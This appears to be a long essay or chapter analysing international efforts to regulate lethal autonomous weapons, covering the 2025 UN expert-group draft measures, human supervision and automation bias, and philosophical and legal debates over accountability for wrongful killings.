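The main measures appear in *Rolling text* (2025), the draft that the expert group (GGE on LAWS) had reached by 18 December 2025. States argued over the wording until the last night, so the draft is a better guide to the ideas than to the exact September terms.

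The draft's first measure prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. Singapore's delegate stressed that this standard is forward-looking and doesn't require perfect prediction, according to the automatic transcript of a final-week session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The frigate's captain can meet the standard if she knows what her gun can reach and what else is likely to fly there, but a commander who sends a drone into a snowstorm can't if nobody has tested it in snow.

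Foreseeing a weapon's effects depends on evidence about how it behaves, but the experts weakened their text on this point. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability after states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes. The following week, the chair told governments that people must still be able to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances, according to the transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The duty to foresee these effects therefore remains, but an officer can more easily claim that he understood a poorly tested weapon well enough.

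The second measure limits the scale of the operation. The December draft mentions the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that the weapon may carry out on its own. Suppose a drone mistakes harmless vehicles for targets at a rate of 0.02 per square kilometre per hour. If it searches four square kilometres for one hour, the expected number of mistakes is 4 × 1 × 0.02 = 0.08. If it searches 25 square kilometres for six hours, the expected number is 3.

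Those figures are only as accurate as the estimated rate. If the true rate is ten times higher, the drone will make about 30 mistakes on the long mission. A limit of two engagements would keep the total at two or fewer even if the estimate were wrong, but after two strikes the drone could no longer hit a real target without new permission.

During the final week, the chair suggested new wording that left out the number of engagements. The ICRC, Egypt, Ireland, Nigeria, Norway and Portugal were among those who wanted it kept. Norway's delegate accepted that the broader phrase "scale of operation" covered it, but argued that making the weapon return for authorisation after a set number of engagements was a very practical way to keep the weapon in line with the commander's intent. That seems right, since a limit on engagements is the only one of the four bounds that still works when the forecast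 is wrong.

Under the third measure, as worded in the December draft, a system must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human involvement, including by learning during the mission. The version before the experts on 1 September required assurances that only a human could change the target and mission parameters, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Without such a rule the other limits would mean little, because a drone could extend its own area of operation or start classifying tractors as tanks, and nobody would have tested it under those conditions.

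Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate the law of war, arguing that a system may lawfully update itself within constraints that people have set. That wording requires someone to judge whether a change is lawful, but there may be nobody to do so during the mission. Turkey recorded its understanding that the measure still allows autonomous functions within parameters that a person has already authorised, including navigation and self-protection. Navigation raises little concern, because a drone that flies around a storm still has the same targets. Self-protection could mean shooting at people who shoot at the drone, which would add human targets to a weapon that its commander may have sent to destroy radars.

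The fourth measure is an off switch. The December draft asks states to ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in good time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The choice matters because an enemy can jam a recall order but not a timer inside the drone. However, a timer doesn't respond to changes after take-off, so a drone that shuts itself down after an hour can still attack a family that arrived in the target area after forty minutes.

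All four measures apply mainly to the people who use the weapon. The December draft also had a paragraph telling states not to make, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The chair removed that paragraph on 3 September and explained, in a session the United Nations transcribed, that some delegations wouldn't accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Human Rights Watch says the final text also no longer refers to design and development. This leaves a gap in the control condition, because a captain can't set a limit that the engineers didn't build into the weapon.

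### What "control and human judgment" asks of a person

The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Judgement here means working out what the law requires, for example by deciding whether a building is a military target and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Control means making the weapon act accordingly. "Context-appropriate" means the kind and amount of control depend on the weapon, the place and the time available, so a gun on an empty sea may need less control than a drone over a town.

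In September the experts reversed the order of the phrase, making it "control and human judgment". Israel supported the change because the old order could suggest that someone must keep controlling the system while it operates. Pakistan objected that calling only the judgment human could imply that a machine could control itself. Norway called the new order a major concession but was willing to accept it if the measures that followed were strong enough.

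Before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that these words set no new legal standard and should not "be read as requiring constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. Such a requirement would rule out every weapon the elements cover. On the frigate, human control has to consist of the sector, speeds and hours the captain sets in advance, plus whatever her operator can do in thirty seconds.

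Norway and Pakistan both wanted stronger wording, but they agreed with Turkey that control need not be constant or direct. The ICRC said the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, which needn't mean controlling the weapon itself directly.

Governments disagreed about what a commander must still be able to do after activation. One version of the text said that people exercise control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine" that the use will comply with the law. Pakistan warned that the determination could then replace the control. For example, a commander could decide in good faith at noon that a six-hour search was lawful, and so fulfill his duty even if he had no way to restrain the drone when villagers returned at three. Pakistan's delegate distinguished between care, a standard of conduct, and capacity, an ability to act, which even a careful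 commander may lack.

Ireland proposed that people must retain the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Norway answered that the wording does not require constant control. If the law requires a fresh judgement at some moment, someone must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon then. On this reading, the frigate easily meets the condition, because little can change in thirty seconds. The six-hour drone meets it only if someone watches for changes and can reach the drone. Both results seem right.

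States also disagreed about whether the four measures are duties. Israel described them as practical tools that may help in some circumstances, and Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. The ICRC regarded them as already a minimum, since they set no maximum area or time and mostly require only that a user *can* do certain things. Pakistan suggested that if the experts could not make the list mandatory, they should at least avoid making it optional. Norway praised the chair's draft for making it neither mandatory nor optional. Such wording helps diplomats agree, but it leaves an officer unsure whether she may launch a drone that she can't recall.

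Turkey added that each "must" in the text binds a state only to the extent of its existing obligations. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the treaty that contains the presumption of civilian status and the duty of constant care. Two states could therefore endorse the same elements and still owe civilians different precautions.

### Two more years in Geneva

The member states met from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the elements. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, with a binding protocol as one option. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate".

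Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Under the convention's consensus rule, one objection could have stopped it.

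Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that the law of war already applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that nobody had made a convincing case for further restrictions. He said states should choose their own forms of human control, and that the weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Israel also considers existing law sufficient. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines, and Washington had sought flexibility in September over how people exercise judgement. Turkey opposed using the experts' work as a step towards a binding instrument, and did not want anyone to read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data.

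Austria answered that without common rules each country would interpret the law for itself, which could undermine the law. It thought that only negotiations with a definite goal, rather than more discussion, could settle the remaining disputes. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations argued that governments should act before armies come to depend on these weapons. Panama's position was that another reason to insist on human control is that courts need to know whom to hold responsible for a war crime.

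The claim that existing law is enough would also have counted against the ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted in advance even though the law of war already prohibited unnecessary suffering. A specific rule is more useful for autonomous weapons than for most, because programmers need to know before the battle what "feasible precautions" means. Russia's claim about reducing harm is a better argument against a total ban than against limits on area, time and targets. A stronger reason for hesitation is that a treaty would do little to restrain the armies most likely to field these weapons if their governments refused to join it.

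### The Red Cross proposal to protect people

The September elements don't prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC had asked the experts to prohibit developing or using any system that would be triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. It also wanted the remaining systems to target only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars.

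The second proposal deals with objects whose status changes. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but not once it goes back to carrying passengers. A tank's status rarely changes in this way, so a target profile written in the morning will probably still be right in the afternoon. Earlier drafts contained a restriction of this kind, but the text that the experts debated in the final week did not.

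The ICRC supports the ban on autonomous weapons that target people because it finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which they would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law. It is concerned about harm to civilians and to soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering, and about breaches of the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. It also expects the weapons to spread. The UN human rights office shares this concern and has warned that armed groups and criminal organisations could acquire them, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

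Under the ban, a drone could still destroy a tank and kill the four soldiers inside, but it could not shoot a fifth soldier standing beside the tank with a rocket launcher. This distinction makes more sense as a rule about evidence than as a rule about who dies, because hardly any tanks contain civilians, while many of the people near a battle are civilians and a sensor can't easily tell which. The sentry gun in Korea's Demilitarized Zone would be illegal if it could fire by itself, while the frigate's gun would remain legal.

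Nathan Wood, who opposes lethal machines on grounds of necessity, rejects the argument that the principle of distinction justifies a blanket ban on them. He argues that distinction governs how people use weapons. Someone can use a rifle to murder a farmer or to stop an attack, and the law forbids the murder without forbidding rifles. Likewise, it might be lawful to use an autonomous weapon that targets people where only enemy fighters are present, but unlawful to use it in a market.

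This is persuasive as an account of existing law, except for weapons that nobody could direct at a military target anywhere. But the ICRC says it wants rules that go beyond existing law, and states are free to ban a weapon that has some lawful uses. They did so with anti-personnel mines, which an army could in principle lay where no civilian would walk. A ban would give up some legitimate military advantage without any benefit if commanders kept these weapons to the few places where they are safe, but the experience with mines is a reason to doubt that they would.

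### What the Pentagon requires of itself

The United States already has national rules for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What counts as appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation, and the directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot.

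Senior officials must review a new autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before units receive it, unless it is exempt. They examine, among other things, whether it can complete engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for instructions. They also look for realistic testing and safeguards against losing control. Supervised weapons that defend ships and staffed bases against sudden attacks by missiles and other equipment are exempt, so the frigate's gun would not need this review. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for an urgent military need.

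These requirements resemble the measures that the experts discussed in Geneva, and go further in applying to designers before the weapon exists. The United States therefore can't object to a treaty on the grounds that such limits are unworkable. But the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive without asking any other government, while a government that leaves a treaty has to do so openly and usually with notice. An order of June 2026 called for the directive to be updated within 90 days, so the 2023 wording may no longer be in force.

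### What a supervisor can check

Many governments rely on a person who watches the weapon and can stop it. How much protection this gives depends first on how much time that person has. The frigate's operator has twenty-five seconds before a missile comes within range of the gun, which is enough to compare its height and speed with an airliner's and perhaps to ask a colleague. If eight missiles arrive together, she has about three seconds for each and can do little more than read the computer's label.

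Drones are slower, but one person may have to supervise many of them. If twenty drones each find a possible target every ten minutes, she has to judge 120 an hour, or one every thirty seconds. In that time she may be able to compare a picture with a map, but she can't find out whether a truck's owner has lent it to the army.

Even with enough time, she may trust the machine too much. This tendency is called automation bias. Researchers study it by giving one group of people a computer aid that is sometimes wrong, while another group does the same task without it to show how many mistakes people would have made anyway. They count errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem because the aid didn't report it, and errors of commission, in which people follow the aid's advice although other information in front of them contradicts it.

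A Geneva security institute, GCSP (2024), told the expert group that research clearly shows people defer more to machines as those machines become more autonomous, which could reduce human control to a formality. A statement to diplomats can't establish how large the effect would be in a particular command post. The Patriot crews of 2003 are a plausible example, since the army had trained them to trust their software. The crew of the Vincennes, by contrast, believed one another when the ship's computer had the right altitude.

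Trusting the machine can also be reasonable. If it is right 98 times in 100, a supervisor who approves everything will be right just as often. She can do better only if she has information the machine didn't have, or notices something it failed to detect.

Suppose a group of drones would make 1,000 strikes, of which 20 would be wrong. A supervisor has time to examine 60 per cent of them. When she is attentive, she stops half of the wrong strikes she examines and 5 per cent of the correct ones. Once she trusts the drones, she stops only 10 per cent of the wrong strikes and 1 per cent of the correct ones. Suppose also that 200 of the strikes, including 15 of the 20 wrong ones, would be in a town. The commander could keep the drones out of the town.

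| Arrangement | Wrong strikes | Correct strikes lost |
|---|---|---|
| No supervisor and no limit | 20 | 0 |
| Attentive supervisor | 14 | 29 |
| Supervisor who trusts the machine | 19 | 6 |
| Drones kept out of the town | 5 | 185 |
| Drones kept out, attentive supervisor | 3.5 | 209 |

With these invented numbers, the limit prevents far more wrongful strikes than the supervisor does, and it works just as well at four in the morning. But it also prevents 185 correct strikes, which a commander who is losing the town may be unwilling to give up. Its benefit also depends on knowing in advance where the mistakes will happen. If they were spread evenly, keeping the drones out of the town would prevent only four of them, and the remaining strikes would be no more accurate than before.

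A limit set in the morning can be out of date by the afternoon if refugees move into a field that was empty on the map. A supervisor is most useful for catching changes like this. She is more likely to notice a column of refugees and call back every drone in the area than to spot the one bad target among 120 in an hour. She needs a view of the whole area and a working link to the drones, and her commander has to give her time to look at something other than the next target.

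Armies can test their supervisors during exercises by mixing known false targets in with real ones and counting how many of the attacks on them the supervisors stop. If supervisors stop two out of twenty, the commander should set the mission's area, hours and number of engagements as if nobody were supervising.

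## Who answers for a wrongful killing?

When a supervised drone kills the wrong people, the supervisor is the easiest person to blame, even if exercises had shown that she could stop only two bad strikes in twenty. The engineers, the officials who bought the drone and the commander who launched it can each blame somebody else. The accountability condition requires identifiable people or institutions to answer for the killing, whether by explaining it, accepting punishment or paying the victims' families. Some philosophers argue that nobody could fairly answer for what an autonomous weapon does, and that this is reason enough never to use one.

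### Sparrow's argument

Robert Sparrow made this argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an aircraft, controlled by artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. The aircraft had reasons for attacking, but they couldn't justify what it did. A human pilot would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom we should try here. His argument has five steps:

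1. An army may fight only in ways that leave someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers can't fairly answer for these deaths, because they built the weapon to learn from experience and to act in ways they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander can't fairly answer for them either. She sent the weapon out but it chose the target, and we don't blame an officer when a subordinate disobeys her.
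4. The machine can't answer for them, because nobody can punish something that doesn't suffer.
5. So nobody is responsible, and an army may not use a weapon that will regularly kill in this way.

For the first step, Sparrow draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that whatever we intentionally do to someone, even an enemy, must respect him as a person. Sparrow thinks that if we kill people and nobody has to answer for it, we are treating them like vermin. The fourth step might fail for a future machine that could suffer. But such a machine would have moral claims of its own, so sending it to die in place of a soldier would gain nothing.

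The second step goes back to *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), a paper on learning machines by the philosopher Andreas Matthias. He argued that people are responsible for a machine only as far as they can predict and control what it does. The maker of an ordinary machine can describe its behaviour in a manual, and is to blame if the manual is wrong. But nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up these machines, so he concluded that there is a responsibility gap, in which no one can fairly be held responsible for a wrongful harm.

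People can be responsible for harm whose details they couldn't predict, as when someone lets a tiger loose in a playground without knowing which child it will attack. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle from negligence law to AI agents, including autonomous weapons. They argue that a person need only have been able to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would come about. They add that because agents have exceeded their instructions in well-publicised incidents, users now knowingly take the risk of unpredictable behaviour. They also cite a 2024 Canadian case in which an airline unsuccessfully claimed that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. This reasoning comes mostly from civil law, so it helps more in deciding who should pay compensation than who should go to prison.

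Sparrow's argument also covers fewer weapons than the broad definition of autonomy does. The frigate's gun, for example, doesn't learn or choose its own reasons, and the captain can foresee what kinds of things will match its target profile.

### Child soldiers and bridges

Sparrow compares the weapons he describes to child soldiers, who are capable enough to choose whom to shoot but too immature to bear full responsibility for it. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the same comparison to argue against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight, and Simpson and Müller have no doubt that Kony and the adults who helped him are responsible for the killings those children committed. Similarly, someone who hands a learner the car keys and stays at home is negligent, even if the learner can nearly drive. By the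 same reasoning, a weapon's near-autonomy doesn't excuse the generals and politicians who send it out.

Simpson and Müller do find a smaller responsibility gap, which they illustrate with a bridge. Public authorities decide how reliable the bridge must be, which Simpson and Müller call its tolerance level. The engineer has to build to that standard, and drivers have to obey the weight limit. If the bridge collapses under a seven-ton truck when the limit was five, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the concrete had too much sand, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if the bridge met a sensible standard and a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, nobody is to blame for the deaths.

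For an autonomous weapon, regulators would set the tolerated rate of wrongful killings, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to use the weapon only in the conditions for which that rate was set. If all of them do their jobs and the weapon still kills a civilian, Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be blameworthy, though someone can still owe compensation. They compare this to a company that sells a malaria drug knowing that a few patients will hallucinate. The company may owe those patients something even if it was right to sell the drug.

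A rate of wrongful killings is tolerable only if the weapon exposes the other side's civilians to less risk than an all-human army would and the remaining risk is as low as technology can make it.

One complaint is that the attacking country's soldiers stay safe at home while foreign civilians bear the risk of a malfunction. Simpson and Müller answer with an example. Suppose 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so that about 40 will die. One policy would cut the expected deaths to 11, but only by raising the risk for a million people to 1 in 100,000, which seems unfair to them. Another would remove the risk for half the population and halve it for the rest, leaving 10 expected deaths. That policy is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer, so it is hard to see who could complain. Autonomous weapons resemble the second policy if they make foreign civilians safer.

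This seems to me the best reply to Sparrow, but it depends on an error rate that armies would need tens of thousands of trials to establish. It also lets the government that wants the weapon set the standard. Bridge inspectors answer to the people who drive over the bridge, but civilians in an enemy country have no say in how many of them that government will accept killing by mistake.

A single killing also can't show whether a weapon met its standard. Simpson and Müller make the same point about the malaria drug and a single patient. Suppose regulators allow one wrongful killing per 100 engagements. In 300 engagements, a weapon that exactly meets this standard will commit three wrongful killings on average, but it has about an 18 per cent chance of committing five or more. Seven or more would be much stronger evidence of a fault, since such a weapon has only about a 3 per cent chance of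 committing that many. So an official who defends a killing as within tolerance must be able to say how many engagements the weapon has been in and how many wrongful killings it has committed.

### Accepting the blame, or accepting the gap

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), propose that a sufficiently senior person could agree in advance to answer for whatever the weapon does. Sparrow's third step then fails, because a commander who freely signed such an agreement can't complain that holding her to it is unfair.

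The proposal would probably make commanders more careful. A general who expects to lose her career over a massacre will want to see the test results before she signs. But signing can't make her guilty of something she couldn't have prevented, just as a mother doesn't become guilty of her son's burglary by offering to serve his sentence. Her signature can commit her to duties that people can take on by agreement, such as resigning, explaining what happened or paying compensation, but it is a poor basis for imprisoning her. The army could also abuse the proposal by finding an ambitious colonel to sign while the ministers who wanted the weapon sign nothing.

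A more radical reply accepts that the gap is real but denies that it settles the matter. A civilian may reasonably prefer the weapon that is less likely to kill her, even if nobody would be to blame for her death. Sparrow can answer, as critics who appeal to dignity do, that a lower death toll doesn't justify disrespecting the victims. But if he is right, his principle also counts against much of conventional warfare, because armies already kill many civilians in lawful attacks and honest accidents for which no court will ever hold anyone responsible.

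Sparrow's defenders can reply that in those cases a person at least made the decision, and would have had to answer for it if it had been criminal. That difference is real, though it offers the families little comfort. The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that leaving some dreadful choices to machines can spare people a moral burden. In war this would be dangerous, because if commanders are relieved that nobody will blame them, they will be tempted to send machines on the missions that most need someone to hesitate.

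### One farm truck

Suppose a commander launches a drone at noon to spend six hours searching for enemy supply trucks around an abandoned village. At three o'clock some families come home, and the drone destroys a farm truck and kills six people, although nobody wanted to kill a civilian. In the manufacturer's trials, the drone misidentified one vehicle in 200 overall, but one in ten of the farm trucks with canvas covers. Its operator was watching twenty drones and had thirty seconds to call off the strike.

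Most war crimes charges fail if no one intended the wrongful killing. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, normally requires prosecutors to prove intent and knowledge. Someone intends a death if she means to cause it or is aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Knowing that there is a 10 per cent risk of death falls far short of that. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was somewhat stricter in 2003, when it convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo. It held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but that negligence could not.

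An engineer who secretly programmed the drone to attack farmers would be a murderer, but one who did careless work is almost certainly not a war criminal. Prosecutors couldn't convict her of assisting the commander's crime unless the commander had committed one. The families might sue her company. American law protects military contractors that built what the government specified and warned it of the dangers they knew about, so a company that hid the figure for canvas-covered trucks would lose that defence. It might still avoid liability because the deaths occurred in combat. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed claims over Iran Air 655 on that ground, against the United States and the companies that had built the cruiser's combat system.

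If her country has joined Additional Protocol I, the official who approved the drone had a duty to check that its use would be lawful. If a prosecutor could show that she had seen the one-in-ten figure and still approved the drone for use over farmland, that would be evidence of recklessness. If she read only the average, she may have been careless. Carelessness isn't an international crime, though national law may punish it as dereliction of duty.

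The case against the commander depends on what she knew and when. If she heard at two o'clock that families were on the road and left the drone flying, she may have breached the duty to call off an attack, and a military court could punish her for negligence. If she had known that 30 canvas-covered trucks would pass the drone, the chance of at least one mistaken strike would have been 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. She would then have known that the drone would almost certainly kill civilians, though not which ones. A court might still treat the deaths as incidental to an attack on supply trucks, and ask only whether the expected harm was excessive.

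To convict the operator, prosecutors would have to prove that she recognised the truck as civilian, had the time and means to stop the strike, and chose not to. If the records show that she faced 120 possible targets an hour, she will probably be cleared.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander who took no part in a crime is still guilty if forces under her effective control committed it, she knew or should have known, and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than intent. But the doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and a drone can't commit one. It would apply if operators had knowingly let drones attack farm trucks while their commander ignored the complaints. Legislators could extend it to a commander who ignores a weapon's known errors, since she can prevent more of them by grounding the drones,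 even though she can't punish a drone.

### Paying without proof of guilt

The law of state responsibility is better suited to a wrongful killing by an autonomous system than criminal law is, because it doesn't require a guilty individual. It treats what a country's armed forces do as the act of the state, and a state that breaks international law owes full reparation. The claimant must still show that the state broke a rule, for instance by failing to take feasible precautions. If everyone made a reasonable mistake, there may have been no breach. The victims' families usually have to rely on their own government to bring the claim, because foreign courts generally grant states immunity for what their armies do in war.

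In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued that an autonomous weapon can seriously violate the law of war without anyone having acted wilfully. She proposed treating such violations as torts, which are civil wrongs, such as causing a car crash, for which the person responsible must pay even if they committed no crime. The state using the weapon would be strictly liable, meaning that it must pay regardless of fault. In a 2022 article, also called *War Torts*, she extended the idea to civilian harm from any weapon, including harm from lawful attacks.

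If states had to pay only for mistakes by autonomous weapons, a government trying to save money might send soldiers instead, even if the soldiers would kill more civilians. The wider version avoids this incentive and would also remove the need to argue about whether a particular drone was autonomous.

States have accepted something similar for satellites. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object is liable for any damage the object does on the ground, even if no one was at fault. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million. But satellites rarely cause such damage, whereas a state at war could face thousands of claims from people it regards as enemies, so governments will be much slower to agree to war torts.

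Strict liability would improve weapons only if the payments were large enough. Suppose a fleet of drones wrongly kills 20 people a year, and a better sensor costing $4 million a year would save 10 of them. A ministry that cared only about money would buy the sensor if each death cost it more than $400,000. The United States paid no more than $300,000 for each Iranian killed on Iran Air 655.

### The person nearest the machine

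In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator tends to get the blame, even if the operator had little control over what happened. She compares the operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs blame that would otherwise damage the reputation of the technology and its makers.

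One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that a signal to close it had been sent. The operators still got much of the blame. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who then had to take control, had little practice flying by hand at that altitude. Elish chose these cases to explain a pattern, so we can't infer from them how common it is.

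The military shootings fit her pattern only in part.

| Incident | Who investigated | Who was punished | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | The US military and the UN's civil aviation agency | Nobody | The United States paid $61.8 million for 248 Iranian victims in a 1996 settlement |
| Patriot shootings, 2003 | The US and British militaries | Nobody was prosecuted | No known settlement beyond military benefits |
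| Flight 752, 2020 | Iran, with a separate Canadian review | An Iranian court sentenced ten people in 2023, one of them to 13 years | Iran offered $150,000 per victim, and the families sued Iran and the airline |

The crew of the Vincennes received almost none of the blame. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci rejected a proposal to send one officer a letter of censure, and in 1990 the Navy gave the captain a medal for his time in command. The United States paid the families over seven years after the shooting, only after Iran had sued it at the International Court of Justice, and did not admit legal liability.

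The faults behind the Patriot shootings were so widely spread that it would have been hard to single anyone out. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado blamed, among other things, Patriot's rules for classifying missiles, the crew's training, and communications equipment that had not yet arrived. American families faced another obstacle, because a 1950 Supreme Court ruling prevents relatives from suing the government over deaths connected with military service.

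Flight 752 comes closest to a moral crumple zone. The commander of the missile unit received a 13-year sentence, while the other nine defendants received between one and three years. He had fired without permission, so he was not blameless. But no senior official went to prison for leaving the airspace open on a night when Iran expected an attack, and many of the families dismissed the trial as a sham. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain took Iran to the International Court of Justice in 2023. The following year, an Ontario judge held the airline fully liable to the families because it couldn't show that it hadn't been negligent in letting the flight leave.

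Accountability was poor in all three incidents, even though people pulled the trigger or failed to stop the launch. Autonomous weapons are therefore not the only cause of poor accountability, but they can make it easier for senior officers to say that nobody decided to use lethal force.

### What the September text requires

The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 says that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines" at any point in a weapon's life. Nearly everyone agrees. *Box V* (2026), a March statement to the experts from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, welcomed the sentence. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, said in November that objects can't be held accountable when things go wrong, according to Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*. But ruling out the machine still leaves the engineer,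 the official, the commander and the operator able to blame one another.

Other clauses in the draft were more useful. States had to ensure individual accountability by keeping these weapons under a responsible chain of human command. They were asked to give personnel clear instructions, training and displays they could understand, which makes it harder for an officer to plead ignorance. States also had to prevent and suppress violations, and have effective internal procedures for investigating and reporting incidents that might have broken the law of war.

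On 3 September the chair shortened two paragraphs, apparently those on suppression and investigation. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, he wanted to reflect states' different obligations and keep only the essence of the second paragraph "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". That principle is a poor fit for investigations, since the main reason to have a rule is that armies are bad at investigating themselves. The final report kept measures on responsibility and accountability, as the chair told the following week's United Nations meeting.

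Human Rights Watch reports that the experts also narrowed the text from all international law to the law of war. Human rights law generally requires an effective investigation when a state's agents kill someone, and it is the main law governing a sentry gun on a peaceful border. The September text would therefore offer little help to a family whose son died at such a border. The family also could not cite the text as proof of a general legal duty, at least against Turkey, which said before the adoption that joining the consensus did not mean accepting these formulations as settled customary law (United Nations transcript).

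Removing the requirements for traceability and explainability hurts investigators most. The ICRC had cited the paragraph containing them as one that put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. People must still be able to understand a weapon's use and effects, which helps a commander before she launches the drone, but nobody is required to keep the evidence investigators would need to work out why it attacked a farm truck.

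### What an inquiry needs to see

The inquiry into Iran Air 655 could disprove the crew's reports of a descent only because the ship's combat system had recorded the flight. For the farm truck, an inquiry would need at least:

- the version of the software and the target profile, with the names of those who approved them;
- the area, hours and other limits that the commander set, and the reports she had received by then;
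- the raw sensor data, as well as the label and score that the software produced from them;
- every message between the drone and its operator, with the times and any loss of contact;
- what else the operator was dealing with during those thirty seconds;
- the drone's other engagements, and the occasions on which it considered a target and held fire.

Raw data matter because a label reading "supply truck, 0.97" only repeats the mistake. With the original images, engineers can run the same software again and see whether it still attacks when they remove the canvas cover from the picture. They need an exact copy of the software, including any random settings it used, but the software doesn't have to generate an explanation of its decision. The last item on the list lets investigators calculate an error rate and judge whether the weapon met the standard its regulators set.

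Storage limits don't justify failing to keep these records. Six hours of video at five megabits a second takes up 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. But a loitering munition destroys its memory card when it hits the target. It could first transmit a still image, its position and its scores. If these come to 100 kilobytes, sending them over a slow link of 100 kilobits a second would take eight seconds, and an enemy jammer might block the transmission. An army could forbid strikes until the record has been received. The frigate's gun has less than eight seconds to fire, so it couldn't follow that rule, but it doesn't need to because its recorder stays on the ship.

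Somebody also has to stop the army from editing the records. Signing each entry and sending a copy to an inspector outside the chain of command would reveal later changes, but not events the army never recorded. Blycha and colleagues propose registering every AI system to at least one identified legal person, so that a court would know whom to start with. For weapons the register would probably have to be secret, and it would settle who must respond to a claim without settling who was at fault. Even so, a registered name would have spared the victims in the farm truck case several years of argument.

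### Does answering for a killing justify it?

A killing can be justified even if nobody ever has to answer for it. Suppose two people survive a shipwreck and reach an uninhabited island, where one attacks the other with an axe and the victim shoots him in self-defence. The shot is justified, although no court will ever hear of it and she may never explain herself to anybody. Accountability is also not enough to justify a killing, since otherwise a rich state could buy permission to kill. An army could investigate every wrongful killing, punish the guilty and pay the families generously, and still have no right to send out a weapon that it knows will kill the wrong people.

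Those responsible for a justified killing still owe something to the victim's family. Simpson and Müller borrow a distinction from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson between infringing a right and violating it. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley to save five people, and so kills a sixth, infringes the sixth person's right to live. If diverting it was permissible, he doesn't violate that right. The victim's family can still reasonably expect an explanation and perhaps help, even though he did nothing wrong. The six people in the farm truck had a right not to be killed, so the state owes their families something whether or not anyone was careless.

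Accountability affects whether lethal force is justified when an army uses the same weapon repeatedly. The first commander may not have known that the weapon makes mistakes with canvas-covered trucks. If nobody investigates, the tenth won't know either, and the army can't call its ignorance reasonable after nine chances to find out. A captain who turns on her gun to save her ship in an emergency can be justified even if her navy has no good procedure for inquiries. But a government that keeps thousands of drones in the air and refuses to count their mistakes cannot say that the risk to civilians is acceptable, because it has chosen not to measure that risk.

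## Which premise fails first when the assumptions change?

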